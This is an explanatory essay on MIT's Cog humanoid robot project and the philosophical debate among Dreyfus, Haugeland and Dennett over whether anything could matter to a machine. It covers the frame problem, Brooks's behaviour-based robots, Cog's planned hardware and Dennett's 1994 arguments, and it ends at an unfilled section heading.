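# The Cog robot project and the dispute over whether anything could matter to a machine

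## What the critics had claimed before 1993

Cog was a humanoid robot, with a torso, head and arms, that Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein began to build at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a member of the team, used the robot to answer philosophers who held that nothing can matter to a computer. For something to matter to an agent in this sense, it must make the agent better or worse off from the agent's own point of view. A chess program is no worse off after losing a thousand games. The critics thought this indifference was a large part of why computers were so bad at ordinary tasks.

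Dennett brought two views about minds to the dispute. The first, functionalism, is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, thirst is the state that lack of water causes, that makes an animal look for a drink, and that goes away once the animal has drunk. Neurons play this role in people, and anything whose circuits played the same role would be thirsty too. Hilary Putnam, in a lecture text in the Gifford Archives, dates his own functionalist account to the early 1960s. Functionalism replaced behaviourism, which, according to a reading for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, defined mental states as tendencies to behave in certain ways given certain stimuli. Functionalists also let inner states affect one another, so a man who believes that a well is poisoned can be thirsty and still not drink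 from it.

The second view concerns what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a phone does this when she expects the program to take her exposed queen because it "wants" to win and "sees" the queen. Her prediction comes true even though she knows nothing about the code. Dennett concluded from cases like this that a system we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* has them. If both views are right, a machine's lack of cares is a shortcoming that a better design could fix.

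### Dreyfus on facts and relevance

When Hubert Dreyfus was teaching Heidegger's philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, students from the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory told him they were succeeding at what philosophers had failed to do for two thousand years. The RAND Corporation then asked him to assess the work of two pioneers of the field, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that RAND released his hostile report in 1965 over their objections. Dreyfus expanded the report into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he revised in 1979 and again in 1992. He also wrote *Mind over Machine* (1986) with his brother Stuart.

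His target was the kind of AI that John Haugeland, a philosopher much influenced by him, would name GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI", in 1985. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland described the idea behind GOFAI, that intelligence consists of a great deal of factual knowledge plus a flexible ability to reason from it. A computer would hold the facts as explicit symbols and reason by applying rules to them. Newell and Simon claimed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, traces this hypothesis back through Leibniz and Hobbes to Descartes. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and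 that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. He allowed readers who doubted these figures to multiply them by ten.

Dreyfus (1992) argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that the size of the figure did not matter. Recognising a chair means understanding how it relates to other furniture, to the shape of the human body and to the fact that people get tired, and none of these is a self-contained item that could be listed. He made the same point against John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who wanted to treat a situation as a physical state and used "being at home" as an example. Dreyfus replied that a man in his backyard is at home although he is not in his house, and that a man standing in the living room of a house he has bought may not be at home if he has not yet moved his furniture in.

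Dreyfus, drawing on Heidegger, argued that the natural repair, storing what each thing is good for along with the other facts about it, only adds more meaningless facts. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (Dreyfus, 2007) restates this objection to such "values". A note that a hammer is for hammering leaves out the nails, the boards, the house that somebody wants to build and the carpenter's skill. A machine with no use for a house has gained only one more entry to look up. This part of his case bears most directly on Cog, since a preference that a programmer writes into a robot looks, on the face of it, like a value in this sense.

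### The frame problem and the regress

The frame problem is how a program can determine which of its stored sentences to revise after a change, without going through all of them. If a computer holds a description of a room and someone moves the table, the positions of the table and the cup on it change, but the colour of the walls does not. Dreyfus saw the frame problem as one version of the wider problem of how any system picks out the facts relevant to what it is doing.

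Minsky proposed a remedy in 1973. The programmer would write a "frame" for each typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, with the facts that normally matter and default values for the details. Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, tested the idea on a story from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and he will make her take it back. Grammatically, "it" refers to the kite Jack already has, but any four-year-old knows that Penny means the new one. To get this right, the program needs a rule that people do not want two of the same thing. It is hard to say which frame that rule belongs in, and the rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles.

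Even if the programmers wrote all the frames, the program would still have to choose the right one, which means recognising that a birthday party is going on. It might go by the number of people in the room, what they are wearing, the temperature, or the day of the week. To determine which of these is relevant, it needs a frame for the broader situation, and to recognise that situation it needs another. The regress stops only at a widest context that does not have to be recognised. Dreyfus thought this context was the human way of life, which people are in without having to identify it by its features, and he saw no way of writing it down for something outside it.

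The regress is a good argument against a program that has to identify its situation from a list of features before it can act. It is less clear how far the argument applies to other programs. Today's language models routinely resolve pronouns like the one in the kite story without having been given a birthday frame, so the story is not evidence against machines in general. Dreyfus himself made a narrower claim. He wrote in 1992 that GOFAI had reached a dead end and gave no reason to think it would ever succeed, but that nobody had proved it impossible.

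### Concern, skill and the body

Dreyfus used an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to explain how people avoid the regress. A man who bets on horses reads in the obituary column that the mother of a jockey called Smith died yesterday. He knows that Smith takes things hard, so for once he bets against what past races suggest. A machine with the same information would have the mother's death stored as a fact about Smith, next to the fact that Smith's second cousin has won an election for dogcatcher in another city. It would have to work out the probable consequences of both facts before it could discard the one about the cousin. The bettor never considers the cousin. Because he wants to win, whatever threatens the bet stands out to him as he reads.

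In this example, caring about the outcome sorts the facts for the bettor before any reasoning starts. Dreyfus could therefore say that if nothing matters to a machine, that lack will make it slow and stupid outside a narrow domain.

*Mind over Machine* added an account of skill. Dreyfus used "coping" to mean skilled everyday action that responds to a situation without reasoning about it, and the brothers described five stages leading to it. In the driving example in the 1998 lecture, a novice shifts gear when the speedometer reads ten, while an advanced beginner listens for the strain of the engine. A competent driver sets goals, and on an exit ramp he attends to the road surface and ignores his passengers' comfort. He has also taken responsibility for how things turn out, so he now feels risk and hope. A proficient driver senses at once that he is going too fast and then works out what to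 do, whereas an expert responds without deliberating. The expert need not use the novice's rules at all. Dreyfus wrote that insisting the rules must still be running unconsciously is like supposing that a cyclist who learned on training wheels now rides on invisible ones.

Critics replied that the brothers had described how expertise feels, and that symbols and rules might still be producing it underneath. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the bettor, who may be discarding the dogcatcher very fast and without noticing. *Mind over Machine* answered that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations and the responses that had worked, an idea Dreyfus later called "somewhat vague and implausible". By 1992 he had a better answer in neural networks, which others had developed and which ran on computers. They had shown that a system can learn to match situations to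 responses without any rules relating their features.

Dreyfus therefore had to say what such networks still lacked, and his answer was needs. He called reinforcement learning, in which a device learns by trial and error from a signal that rates each step, a small step in the right direction. But a programmer has to write the rule that sets the signal. The problem supplies that rule for a board game or a shortest route, but nobody knows how to write one for ordinary human life. People do without such a rule because they can tell directly from their needs, desires and emotions whether things are going well. If people have these only because they grew up in a culture and have living bodies, which can do some things and be hurt by others, then learning machines, he concluded, had a very long way to go. A GOFAI programmer would have to spell out everything that people understand just by being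 human. The builder of a learning machine would avoid that task, but the machine would have to share enough human concerns to generalise as people do. Dreyfus thought building such a machine was at least as unlikely to succeed as GOFAI.

Brey finds Dreyfus unclear about how much of this depends on having a body, and separates two claims. The first is that intelligence needs a body to operate. That is plausible for catching a ball but implausible for algebra, since people who lose the use of their limbs go on thinking. The second is that intelligence needs a body to develop. This is more plausible, because children first use words and numbers on things they can see and handle. Anyone who wanted to build a robot and let it grow up among people would have reason to hope the second claim is true.

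### Haugeland on giving a damn

Haugeland made a separate claim in his 1979 paper "Understanding Natural Language". Lancaster University's lecture notes on the paper, *The Prospects for AI*, give his formula as "computers don't give a damn". He thought that understanding some of what people say takes general knowledge and some takes a grasp of the situation, much as Dreyfus had said, but that some also takes a self with something to lose.

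Haugeland's best example is about a friend's white rat, which used to follow her around the campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it bolted so far up the inside of her jeans that she could not take a step without the risk of crushing it. "Very sheepishly", as Haugeland tells it, she took the jeans down in public and retrieved the rat, and the passers-by applauded. Someone translating this into German must choose among several words for "sheepish", which lean towards simple, stupid or bashful. To choose correctly, the translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland argued that only someone with a sense of himself, one that is important to him and that events can awkwardly compromise, knows what embarrassment is. He used other stories to make the same argument about guilt and shame. He also rejected the idea that programmers could deal with plain English first and leave such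 cases for later, because he suspected that plain English is full of them.

Haugeland's language test for machine intelligence exposes a weakness in the argument. A machine passes if a text enables it to answer the questions that the text would enable competent people to answer. A program that had seen enough German might pick the word for "bashful" without ever having been embarrassed. If it passed the test that way, Haugeland would have to say either that it understood the story after all or that understanding involves something more than the test can detect. If he chose the second answer, a functionalist would ask what that additional thing does.

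Haugeland returned to the subject in the closing chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the book in which he coined "GOFAI". He discussed feelings, moods and self-regard as parts of human life that GOFAI had set aside but perhaps needed. His argument addressed GOFAI and left out robots, a gap that Dennett used in his 1994 reply. Haugeland was less accommodating later, in the interview with Pagondiotis. He argued that a person can refuse to do what he is told because he can take responsibility for what he values, and he was "quite confident that computational machines are incapable of it". Those machines would presumably include a robot with computers for a brain.

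### Brooks's insects

While this argument went on, Brooks was building robots at MIT. Older robots such as Shakey, built in California in the late 1960s, kept a symbolic model of their surroundings, used it to plan, carried out a step and then updated the model. This was very slow. Brooks left out the model. His method, which came to be called behaviour-based robotics, builds a robot from many simple loops that run straight from sensing to acting. The subsumption architecture is his way of stacking these loops in layers. Each layer is a complete behaviour that works on its own, and a higher layer can override the output of a lower one while the lower one keeps running.

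His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The lowest layer, *avoid*, computed a push away from every nearby object. With only this layer switched on, Allen sat in the middle of the room until someone walked up to it, and then it scurried away. The next layer made it wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The top layer, *explore*, looked for a distant open place and replaced the random heading with one that led there. If a chair stood between Allen and a far doorway, *explore* kept supplying the heading to the door while *avoid* added a push away from the chair as Allen approached, and the sum of the two steered Allen around it. Once Allen had passed the chair, the push faded and Allen continued toward the door. Allen had no map or plan that included the chair, so it had no description to correct if somebody moved the chair.

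In this small way the frame problem does not arise. Brooks explained this by saying that the world is its own best model, which is close to what Dreyfus had been saying about human beings since 1972. In 1986, the year Brooks published this approach, graduate students at the MIT laboratory invited Dreyfus to speak on why AI researchers should study Heidegger. Brooks denied getting anything from Heidegger, but later wrote that Dreyfus had been right about many issues, including how closely people's dealings with the world depend on their having bodies. So a leading roboticist agreed with the critics that a central store of facts and rules was the wrong place to start.

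Dreyfus called the approach an important advance but did not think it met his objection. Brooks's robots respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings, which Brooks chose. What is relevant to Allen never changes, so Allen never has to find out what is relevant. In Dreyfus's phrase, such robots "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. Allen also swerves away from walls without anything in its three layers making a collision bad *for* it.

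Dreyfus himself had considered a possible way out of the regress. He observed that babies seem to be born wired to respond to certain things crucial to their survival, such as nipples and smiles. One might program a machine with similar reflexes and let it learn the rest. His reservations were that nobody in AI was working on this and that nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to a flexible grasp of its situation. The Cog project would remove the first reservation. The second remained in 1993, as did the question of whether a robot with a body and built-in preferences would come to have concerns of its own or would only carry a longer list of values from its programmers.

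## The 1993 plan to build a humanoid robot

In *Building Brains for Bodies*, an August 1993 memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Brooks and Stein proposed to spend five years building a series of robots in human form. Their engineering goal was a general-purpose robot that could use its hands and act on its own, and their scientific goal was to understand human cognition. Engineers had made human-shaped robots before, such as WABOT-II at Waseda University in Japan, but Brooks and Stein thought nobody had seriously tried to give one human-like thought processes. They attributed this to a lack of computing power, and parallel computers, which run many processors at once, now seemed to provide enough. They expected to make only a start on a few problems, and to gain more from the attempt than from the robot itself.

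Brooks and Stein planned a series of humanoids because of what they and their colleagues had learned from building over a hundred mobile robots. A single robot meant for every experiment had required too many compromises, and graduate students needed their own machines for experiments that ran for hundreds of hours. Each redesign also broke down less often than the last. Brooks and Stein therefore expected to discard the first humanoid's hardware within months and keep its software.

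In June 1994 Brooks gave MIT News (1994) an informal test of success, which was whether the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. People can feel bad about throwing away a doll, so the students' guilt would not have shown that being switched off mattered to the robot.

### From insects to an infant

Until then Brooks had wanted to approach human intelligence in small steps. Joanna Bryson, who worked on Cog as a graduate student from 1993 to 1995, recalls in *The attentional spotlight* (2006) that he planned to build insects first, then an iguana, then a cat and, if the cat went well, possibly a human. He reasoned that researchers who could not understand an insect's intelligence could not dream of building a person's. During a sabbatical in 1992, after a long dispute over his tenure, he decided that he had only one more major fight left in him and would go straight to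 building a human. He chose a two-year-old to make the task easier. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* gives a similar account and adds that Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, inspired the project.

These are reasons for a man in mid-career to hurry, but they do not show that he could skip the iguana and the cat. Dennett (1994) described the project to a Royal Society meeting in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*. In the discussion, the philosopher Andy Clark said that Cog seemed to contradict Brooks's argument that researchers should study robots that behave like insects before they studied human intelligence. Dennett replied that Brooks had already built insect-like robots, that insect minds are not very interesting, and that the team was now exploring the space between the insect and the adult human. His reply explains why the team wanted to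 move on from insects, but not why it was ready to skip the iguana and the cat, which are also in that space.

In his paper, Dennett suspected that building an adult mind by hand would be far too much work, and that building an infant and letting it grow up might be much easier. The second robot could start with a copy of whatever the first had learned. Animals cannot pass on their learning through their genes, so Dennett hoped that a few months or years in a laboratory might achieve some of what took evolution millions of years.

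He also accepted that a machine needs millions if not billions of separate pieces of knowledge to deal with people on their own terms, which is more than Minsky had estimated. The team hoped Cog would acquire them by living among people, so that nobody would have to type them in. If this worked, Cog would avoid the task that Dreyfus thought hopeless for GOFAI. But the plan relied on Cog growing out of its fixed responses as a child does, and it did not explain how that happens, which Dreyfus had said was missing.

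Bryson came to doubt that Brooks's choice of a two-year-old was the easier one. In the original subsumption architecture, Brooks's layered control system, each module stored only its current state, one of a few preset ones, but a two-year-old is still forming her categories, so she must be storing a great deal of experience she has not yet sorted. Bryson suspects that a skilled adult resembles a behaviour-based robot more closely than a small child does. This fits Dreyfus's account of skill, in which an expert simply responds, without the thinking a beginner needs.

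She does not believe the faculty expected to fail, although some of the students did. Brooks took the plan seriously enough to worry that Cog might turn out to be autistic.

### From bodily responses to symbols

The team wanted the robot to have a humanlike body because of a hypothesis that Brooks and Stein took from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. Lakoff and Johnson held that all thought and language grow out of patterns in how people sense and move, as when people "confront" difficulties or "base" one claim on another. Bryson used Johnson's example of a path in *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, a paper she wrote while on the project. A child learns what a path is by moving to places she wants to reach. Later she understands growing up as a journey along a path, and later still she understands a career as a kind of growing up. On this view, a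 machine that has never gone anywhere lacks the experience needed to form the idea of a career.

The examples show that bodily experience has shaped the language. They are weaker evidence that each speaker needs that experience, since people blind from birth use "I see what you mean" correctly. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998) later justified copying people more simply, without relying on Lakoff and Johnson, by arguing that humans are the only systems everyone accepts as intelligent.

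Brooks and Stein also needed an alternative to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which treats symbols as a layer that hides the details of sensing and moving. They compared that layer to the ones and zeros of digital electronics. A circuit carries voltages, but designers can usually ignore this. When someone flips a switch, however, its contacts bounce, and the voltage jumps before it settles. An engineer has to add a circuit to smooth out the jumps, and may never be able to describe that circuit in ones and zeros. Brooks and Stein argued that a theory of mind that starts from symbols similarly cannot explain how a body's sensors produce those symbols.

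Brooks and Stein proposed to fill the gap in three steps. In the first, the robot's simple loops come to treat many different stimuli alike. They called such groupings of stimuli "proto-symbols". Suppose the robot gathers red blocks into a pile, whatever their angle or the lighting. An observer can usefully say, "It put the red blocks together", although the robot contains no symbol for red. It may contain a wire that carries a positive voltage whenever something red is in view. The observer can take that voltage to represent red, but Brooks and Stein wrote that for the robot, the voltage simply *is* the presence of something red.

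In the second step, the processes that a red block normally sets off would start internally, with no block in view, so the robot could rehearse a stack before building it. Brooks and Stein cited the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, who had found that parts of the visual cortex are involved when people imagine seeing something.

The third step is language. A robot that can tell itself "I am putting the red blocks together" can view its own activity as an observer would. The symbols, which until then existed only in other people's descriptions of the robot, become part of its own explanation of itself. Brooks and Stein called this "the trick of consciousness", meaning the idea that one part of us is observing another.

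Brooks's insects already came close to the first step, and Stein had tried a version of the second on a mobile robot. The third step must accomplish the most and is the least worked out. It assumes that the robot can learn a language, and a sceptic could object that nobody learns the word "red" without already being able to treat a sound as standing for something.

Even if all three steps worked, none would make one outcome better for the robot than another. The robot could sort blocks, imagine them and talk about them without caring whether they ended up in a pile. Brooks and Stein cited Haugeland's 1985 book for the term GOFAI, but they did not take up its suggestion that intelligence may need feelings and moods. They did not cite Dreyfus.

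### The planned body and computer

The first torso measured about 18 inches from the base of the spine to the base of the neck, the size of a smallish adult's. The hips and neck would each have three degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The robot would take about three seconds to lean or twist into any position, slower than a person, and would turn its head at 90 degrees a second.

Brooks and Stein chose some of the sensors with Lakoff and Johnson in mind. Strain gauges on the spine would register the robot's posture and anything heavy in its hands. Heat sensors on the motors would show how much work it had done recently, and current sensors how hard it was working at that moment. The robot was to use these signals to feel symmetry and imbalance, and even to "experience relief when it relaxes its body". This is the closest their description of the body comes to Haugeland's subject,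 and it claims more than the sensors could provide. A heat sensor can register that a motor has cooled, but cooling is a relief only to something that was uncomfortable before, and nothing in the torso's design would have made the robot uncomfortable when a motor was hot.

Each eye had two small black-and-white cameras, one with a 115-degree field of view and one with a 20-degree field. The pair imitated the human retina, which sees detail only in a small central area called the fovea. To keep up with the flow of images, the team reduced each one to 128 by 128 pixels, a sixteenth of the number they wanted, according to *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1994), the journal version of the memo. Each pixel of the wide camera covered nearly a degree. A face two metres away would be about five pixels wide, enough to detect that something had moved but not to tell who it was. In the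 narrow camera, the same face would be about 27 pixels wide.

The robot therefore had to keep turning its narrow cameras towards whatever the wide ones had picked up. Brooks and Stein wanted about three saccades, or eye jumps, every second, with a pause of 250 milliseconds after each. That leaves about 80 milliseconds for each jump. Dennett put the human rate at four or five fixations a second. He also said that Cog's narrow cameras sat above the wide ones because this was simpler to build than putting the sharp area in the middle. The team was betting that the difference would not matter.

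The arms were to give way when pushed, so that people could safely hand the robot things and the robot could explore its own body by touch, but they also had to lift a few pounds. By 1994 the design had six degrees of freedom in each arm and springs at every joint. The hands would be crude, perhaps with a single degree of freedom, because Brooks and Stein thought nobody yet knew how to make good hands that were easy to use. For hearing, they planned three microphones in 1993 and four in 1994. The extra microphones made up for the lack of outer ears, whose shape people depend on to judge the height of a sound's source.

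Most parallel computers of the day were built to finish a calculation, such as a simulation of a flowing liquid, as soon as possible. Cog's computer instead had to run continuously, with each processor dealing with one image or sound before the next arrived and passing on the result in time for the eyes and neck to move together. Brooks and Stein could therefore leave out the elaborate shared memory of other parallel computers and connect the processors with fixed cables.

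The team used Motorola 68332 processors running at 16 MHz, each with one megabyte of working memory, and plugged sixteen into each board. The design allowed for up to 256 processors. Dennett reported four boards in 1994, for a total of 64 processors and 64 megabytes of working memory. He compared this to 64 Macintosh II computers linked together, and admitted that "Cog has a tiny brain". The team was betting that this would be enough to control human-like activities at human speed. Dennett wrote that if that estimate was too optimistic by even a factor of ten, the whole project would be hopeless.

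### Multiple drafts by 1996

Brooks and Stein ended the memo with a chart of what the robot would learn, marked off in years from September 1993 to September 1997. The earliest entries include quick eye movements (saccades), following a moving object smoothly, and the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The strand for the hands follows a baby's development. The robot would bring its hands together in front of its body, link them, and then grasp things and pass them from hand to hand, before going on to "body-based metaphors". It would first notice faces, then remember them, and then recognise them. For sound, the entries run from locating a noise to picking out human voices and a "proto language". The chart also includes imagination and the use of symbols, and its bottom line reads "Multiple-drafts emergence". Bryson dates that last entry to 1996.

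The multiple drafts model is Dennett's theory of consciousness, which he had published in 1991 and developed further with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. According to the theory, the brain runs many processes of interpretation in parallel, and they compete to influence what a person does, says and remembers. There is no place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. For example, when a woman hears a bang in the street, one process might interpret it as a gunshot, and she starts to duck. Another interprets it as a car backfiring, and a second later she says she heard a car backfire. Dennett holds that there is no further question of which interpretation reached consciousness first, because there is no point in the brain's processing that an interpretation must reach to become conscious.

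Bryson remembers Dennett applying the same idea to vision in his talks from this period. People seem to be aware of a whole room at once, yet someone hunting for her keys may finally find them in the middle of the table. She had fully perceived only what she was attending to, and her brain had not filled in the rest. A brain that works this way does not need a complete inner copy of the room, and Brooks had built his insects without one. According to Bryson, Dennett and the roboticists were approaching the same problem from different directions. Dennett wanted to explain why conscious experience is so inconsistent, while the roboticists worried about how many inconsistent modules could produce orderly behaviour.

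Brooks and Stein proposed a comparison for the later years of the project. Some humanoids would act continuously on what they were sensing at that moment, as the multiple drafts model suggests, while others would build an elaborate model of the world before acting. They expected the first kind to behave more like people. They did not say how they would measure this, but one possible experiment is to swap an object that the robot is not attending to. People often fail to notice such swaps. A robot that kept no inner copy of the scene should miss them too, while a robot with a complete copy should notice them.

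Such a result would have given Dennett's theory only limited support. Brooks had rejected central world models for engineering reasons years before the project began, and his approach predicts the same outcome. The multiple drafts model also makes a claim about what consciousness is, and someone who thinks that neither robot is conscious could accept the result without accepting that claim. Dennett, as a functionalist, would have replied that there was nothing further to accept. But functionalism was in dispute, so the experiment could not have settled the matter.

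In this kind of robotics, Bryson explains, "emergence" means that something arises without anyone explicitly programming it, so the team could not simply install multiple drafts and would have had to recognise them when they appeared. In her paper from the project, Bryson also asked whether emergence would scale up from simple robots to human-like behaviour. It would scale only if evolution had made people out of few enough basic behaviours for engineers to find and understand them. In 2006 she reported that the project had never come close to testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped.

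It would be unfair to make much of the date, because the memo began as an application to the US National Science Foundation for a "grand challenge" grant, and Bryson notes that the agency required a dated timeline. In the journal version, Brooks and Stein removed the chart's years and the statement that the project would last five years, but they kept "Multiple-drafts emergence".

The National Science Foundation rejected the application. Brooks and Stein had already started work on the first robot in the summer of 1993, using parts they had in stock and others bought with small sums left over from unrestricted donations. They also thanked the Matsushita Corporation of Japan, a General Electric faculty award and an MIT career development chair for supporting the research. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, paid for some of the laboratory's AI work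 through a Navy contract, but Brooks and Stein did not say how much of that money went to the humanoid. At first they could afford only a torso that could not move about and had no arms, hearing or colour vision.

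## Dennett's 1994 argument that things could matter to Cog

On 14 April 1994, Dennett spoke about Cog at the Royal Society in London and discussed whether a robot could ever be conscious. The Cog team wanted a robot that could deal with people reliably and at human speed, take care of itself, and tell its designers things about itself that they could hardly learn by examining it. They did not aim to make it conscious, but it would have to do many of the things that people associate with consciousness. Dennett thought the team might learn which of these were truly hard without first settling whether the robot was conscious.

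Dennett did not expect anyone ever to make a robot that was conscious in just the way people are, and consciousness was not a goal of the project. He did hope that the work on self-protection, hand-eye coordination and dealing with people would reveal what is sufficient for the higher mental abilities, and perhaps for some kind of consciousness that even sceptics would accept.

Dennett wrote a new opening for a symposium in Kyoto that September and left most of the rest unchanged. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) argued that the best reason to believe in future conscious robots is that people are conscious and "we are a sort of robot ourselves". He meant that a human being is a physical mechanism that natural selection designed and that controls and maintains itself. A conscious machine, unlike a perpetual motion machine, would therefore break no law of nature.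 He still would not bet against the sceptics, because he thought conscious robots would probably always cost too much to make. A critic who accepts that people are physical mechanisms can still ask whether a machine made of motors and chips could be like them in the relevant ways. Dennett then went through the reasons for thinking that it could not.

### Four reasons for doubt

Dennett arranged these reasons so that someone who gives up one can fall back on the next. The oldest is dualism, the view that consciousness requires an immaterial mind. He answered it with examples from the history of science. Thales, an early Greek philosopher, thought that a magnet had a soul, but physicists now understand magnetism very well, and biologists have explained reproduction in terms of molecules. Dennett asked why the brain should be the only physical thing in contact with another realm, and how that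 contact would work. These past successes don't prove that science will also explain consciousness, but this hardly affects the dispute about Cog, because Haugeland told Pagondiotis that he rejected dualism too.

A materialist can still hold that consciousness needs an organic brain. If this means that living tissue has a power beyond its chemistry, it is vitalism, which biochemists have refuted. Dennett took seriously the more modest claim that the brain's processes are so fast and compact that engineers may be unable to reproduce them in other materials. A robot without organic parts might then be too clumsy for some task that consciousness requires. This would be an engineering limit, so if someone invented a cheap organic fabric that worked as a neural network, roboticists should use it. Brooks already worried that the noise of Cog's motors would interfere with its hearing, and his laboratory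 was trying to develop silent artificial muscles.

Some people accept that silicon could replace neurons but still feel that nothing manufactured could be conscious. Dennett called the view that a thing lacks some quality merely because of how it came to exist "origin chauvinism". His example was a perfect imitation of a wine he called Chateau Plonque. The vineyard's owners may have a legal right to the name, but the imitation is just as good to drink. Likewise, an atom-for-atom copy of a woman might have no claim to her house, but he thought it preposterous to say that the copy felt nothing.

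The copy is a good argument that origin alone cannot determine whether things matter to someone. It supports the claim about Cog less than it may seem to, because the copy has everything the woman now has, whereas Cog was a torso with a very small computer. A sceptic can agree with Dennett about the wine and the copy but still say that Cog lacks something people have now, such as a metabolism or a grasp of their situation.

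Dennett wanted Cog to have an infancy for practical reasons only. He compared building an adult mind by hand to making Spielberg's *Schindler's List* entirely by computer animation. Each frame is only a grid of grey dots, so animators could in principle have drawn them all. Filming actors is far easier, because their reactions to one another supply the detail. A long infancy would supply detail for a robot in the same way. On Dennett's view, the same adult robot would be just as conscious if engineers somehow assembled it without an infancy.

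The remaining objection is that robots will always be too simple to be conscious. A person consists of billions of cells, each containing machinery that no engineer can yet build. If consciousness needed all of this, building one conscious robot would use up the planet's engineering resources for millennia. Dennett called this objection scientifically boring and thought it was probably wrong. An artificial heart valve is much simpler than a natural one and works very well. He expected crude but usable artificial eyes, and he asked why engineers should not go on to replace the optic nerve and then parts of the brain. John Searle and Bruce Mangan, two critics of functionalism, thought they would eventually reach a part that nothing could replace. Dennett saw no reason to believe this, provided one accepted some loss of function.

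However, the losses from crude parts could add up until a brain stopped doing whatever produces consciousness. People would then argue about whether what remained was too crude to count as conscious. Dennett also found that debate boring, but it is hard to avoid with a robot as simple as Cog.

### A real body and its symbols

Many AI researchers thought robotics was a waste of money because a simulation would reveal the same principles more cheaply. Dennett agreed that simulations are often enough. Economists, for example, do not build small robotic stock exchanges, and engineers have mostly stopped building scale models of bridges. He therefore found it somewhat surprising that the Cog team was conceding Dreyfus's point that a real body in the real world is crucial to consciousness.

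Dennett's reason for the concession differed from Dreyfus's. He argued that a body makes designers face problems they would otherwise overlook or misjudge, and denied that it supplies a special ingredient missing from a simulation. Cog's springy arms, for instance, would give way under a load, so for delicate work the robot would have to learn to steady an elbow or wrist on the table, as people do. Its rapid eye movements would gradually knock the cameras out of alignment, and the software would have to compensate. Someone simulating Cog would include this drift only if they had thought of it. When Igor Aleksander of Imperial College asked in the discussion whether studying consciousness requires a body, Dennett answered that software able to cope with drifting, inaccurate parts might prove powerful for other tasks too.

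This is a reasonable case for building robots, though Dennett called it a hunch, and in making it he concedes much less than Dreyfus had claimed. Dreyfus thought that people can tell what is relevant because they have bodies with needs. If a body only helps engineers discover design problems, then engineers who had discovered them all could put the solutions into a simulation and would not need the robot.

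Fred Dretske, a philosopher at Stanford, also noticed that Dennett's remarks about the copy implied that two identical systems would both be conscious even if only one was situated in a world. Yet Dennett later seemed to treat being situated as essential. Dennett replied that the copy would also have to be in some environment, and that any system is situated as soon as it acts. Dennett's distinction between principle and practice resolves most of the remaining tension. The copied woman would start with everything the original had acquired over a lifetime, whereas Cog would have to acquire it.

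A body also bears on what critics called the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had described in 1990. A program may link "milk" to "cow" and "cow" to "animal", but these links connect symbols only to other symbols, not to the things they stand for. Dennett had dismissed a version of this criticism in 1969 and still did. He argued that nobody had to settle it in Cog's case, because anything that served as a symbol in Cog would come from its interactions with real things. Shurville, of the University of Brighton, asked whether observers could identify such symbols. Dennett said they could, because someone monitoring Cog's face-tracking module would see a data structure that followed a person's face around the room.

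Cog would have had no such contact with Chicago, but neither has a small child who has only heard that her grandmother lives there. Dennett thought people should decide whether Cog was talking about Chicago the same way they decide it for the child. This seems right, but grounding gives a symbol something to be about without making anything matter to the symbol's owner. A missile's guidance system contains a state that tracks a real aircraft, and the missile is no better off for hitting it.

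### The funny bones

Cog's elbows were Dennett's most detailed example of how a robot could look after itself. He called the motors that stuck out from them Cog's "funny bones". He wrote about the elbows in the present tense, although a photograph printed with the paper shows Cog before the team had attached its arms. Instead of protecting the motors with heavy armour, the team planned to cover them with patches of piezoelectric membrane, which produces a voltage when pressed, so that any contact would set off an alarm.

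Suppose Cog reaches for a cup and hits the table with its elbow. The membrane sends a signal, the control system treats it as an alarm, and the arm draws back. After a few such bumps, Cog should learn to reach along a path that keeps its elbow clear of the table. If it doesn't learn quickly, the programmers will have to install the rule themselves. The team also had to build in an alarm to stop Cog from hitting its own camera, much as reflexes protect a baby's eyes.

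The same membrane was to cover the fingertips, where Cog would often be seeking contact. The signal when a finger touches a cup could be identical to the signal when the elbow hits a table, but the first should make the hand close and the second should make the arm retreat. Dennett concluded that whether a signal is a pain or a gentle touch depends on how the central system responds to it, not on anything in the signal itself. Either experience or a programmer could change that response.

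Dennett said that human touch nerves work in the same way. The comparison is rather loose, since people have separate nerve endings that respond to damage, but his point about Cog does not depend on it. He was applying functionalism, which counts the signal in a wire as a pain signal if it does what pain does, causing retreat and later caution.

Lift doors also reverse when they touch somebody's arm, but few people would say that this bothers the lift. Dennett's argument required Cog to differ from the lift. In his description, the elbow alarm would protect Cog's own body, Cog would learn from it, and it would be one of many connected preferences. Cog was also meant to enjoy learning, dislike error, look for novelty and perhaps crave praise. Dennett wrote that readers who disliked such words could speak of "goal-registrations and preference-functions" instead, as long as these corresponded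 roughly to human desires.

### The answer to Haugeland

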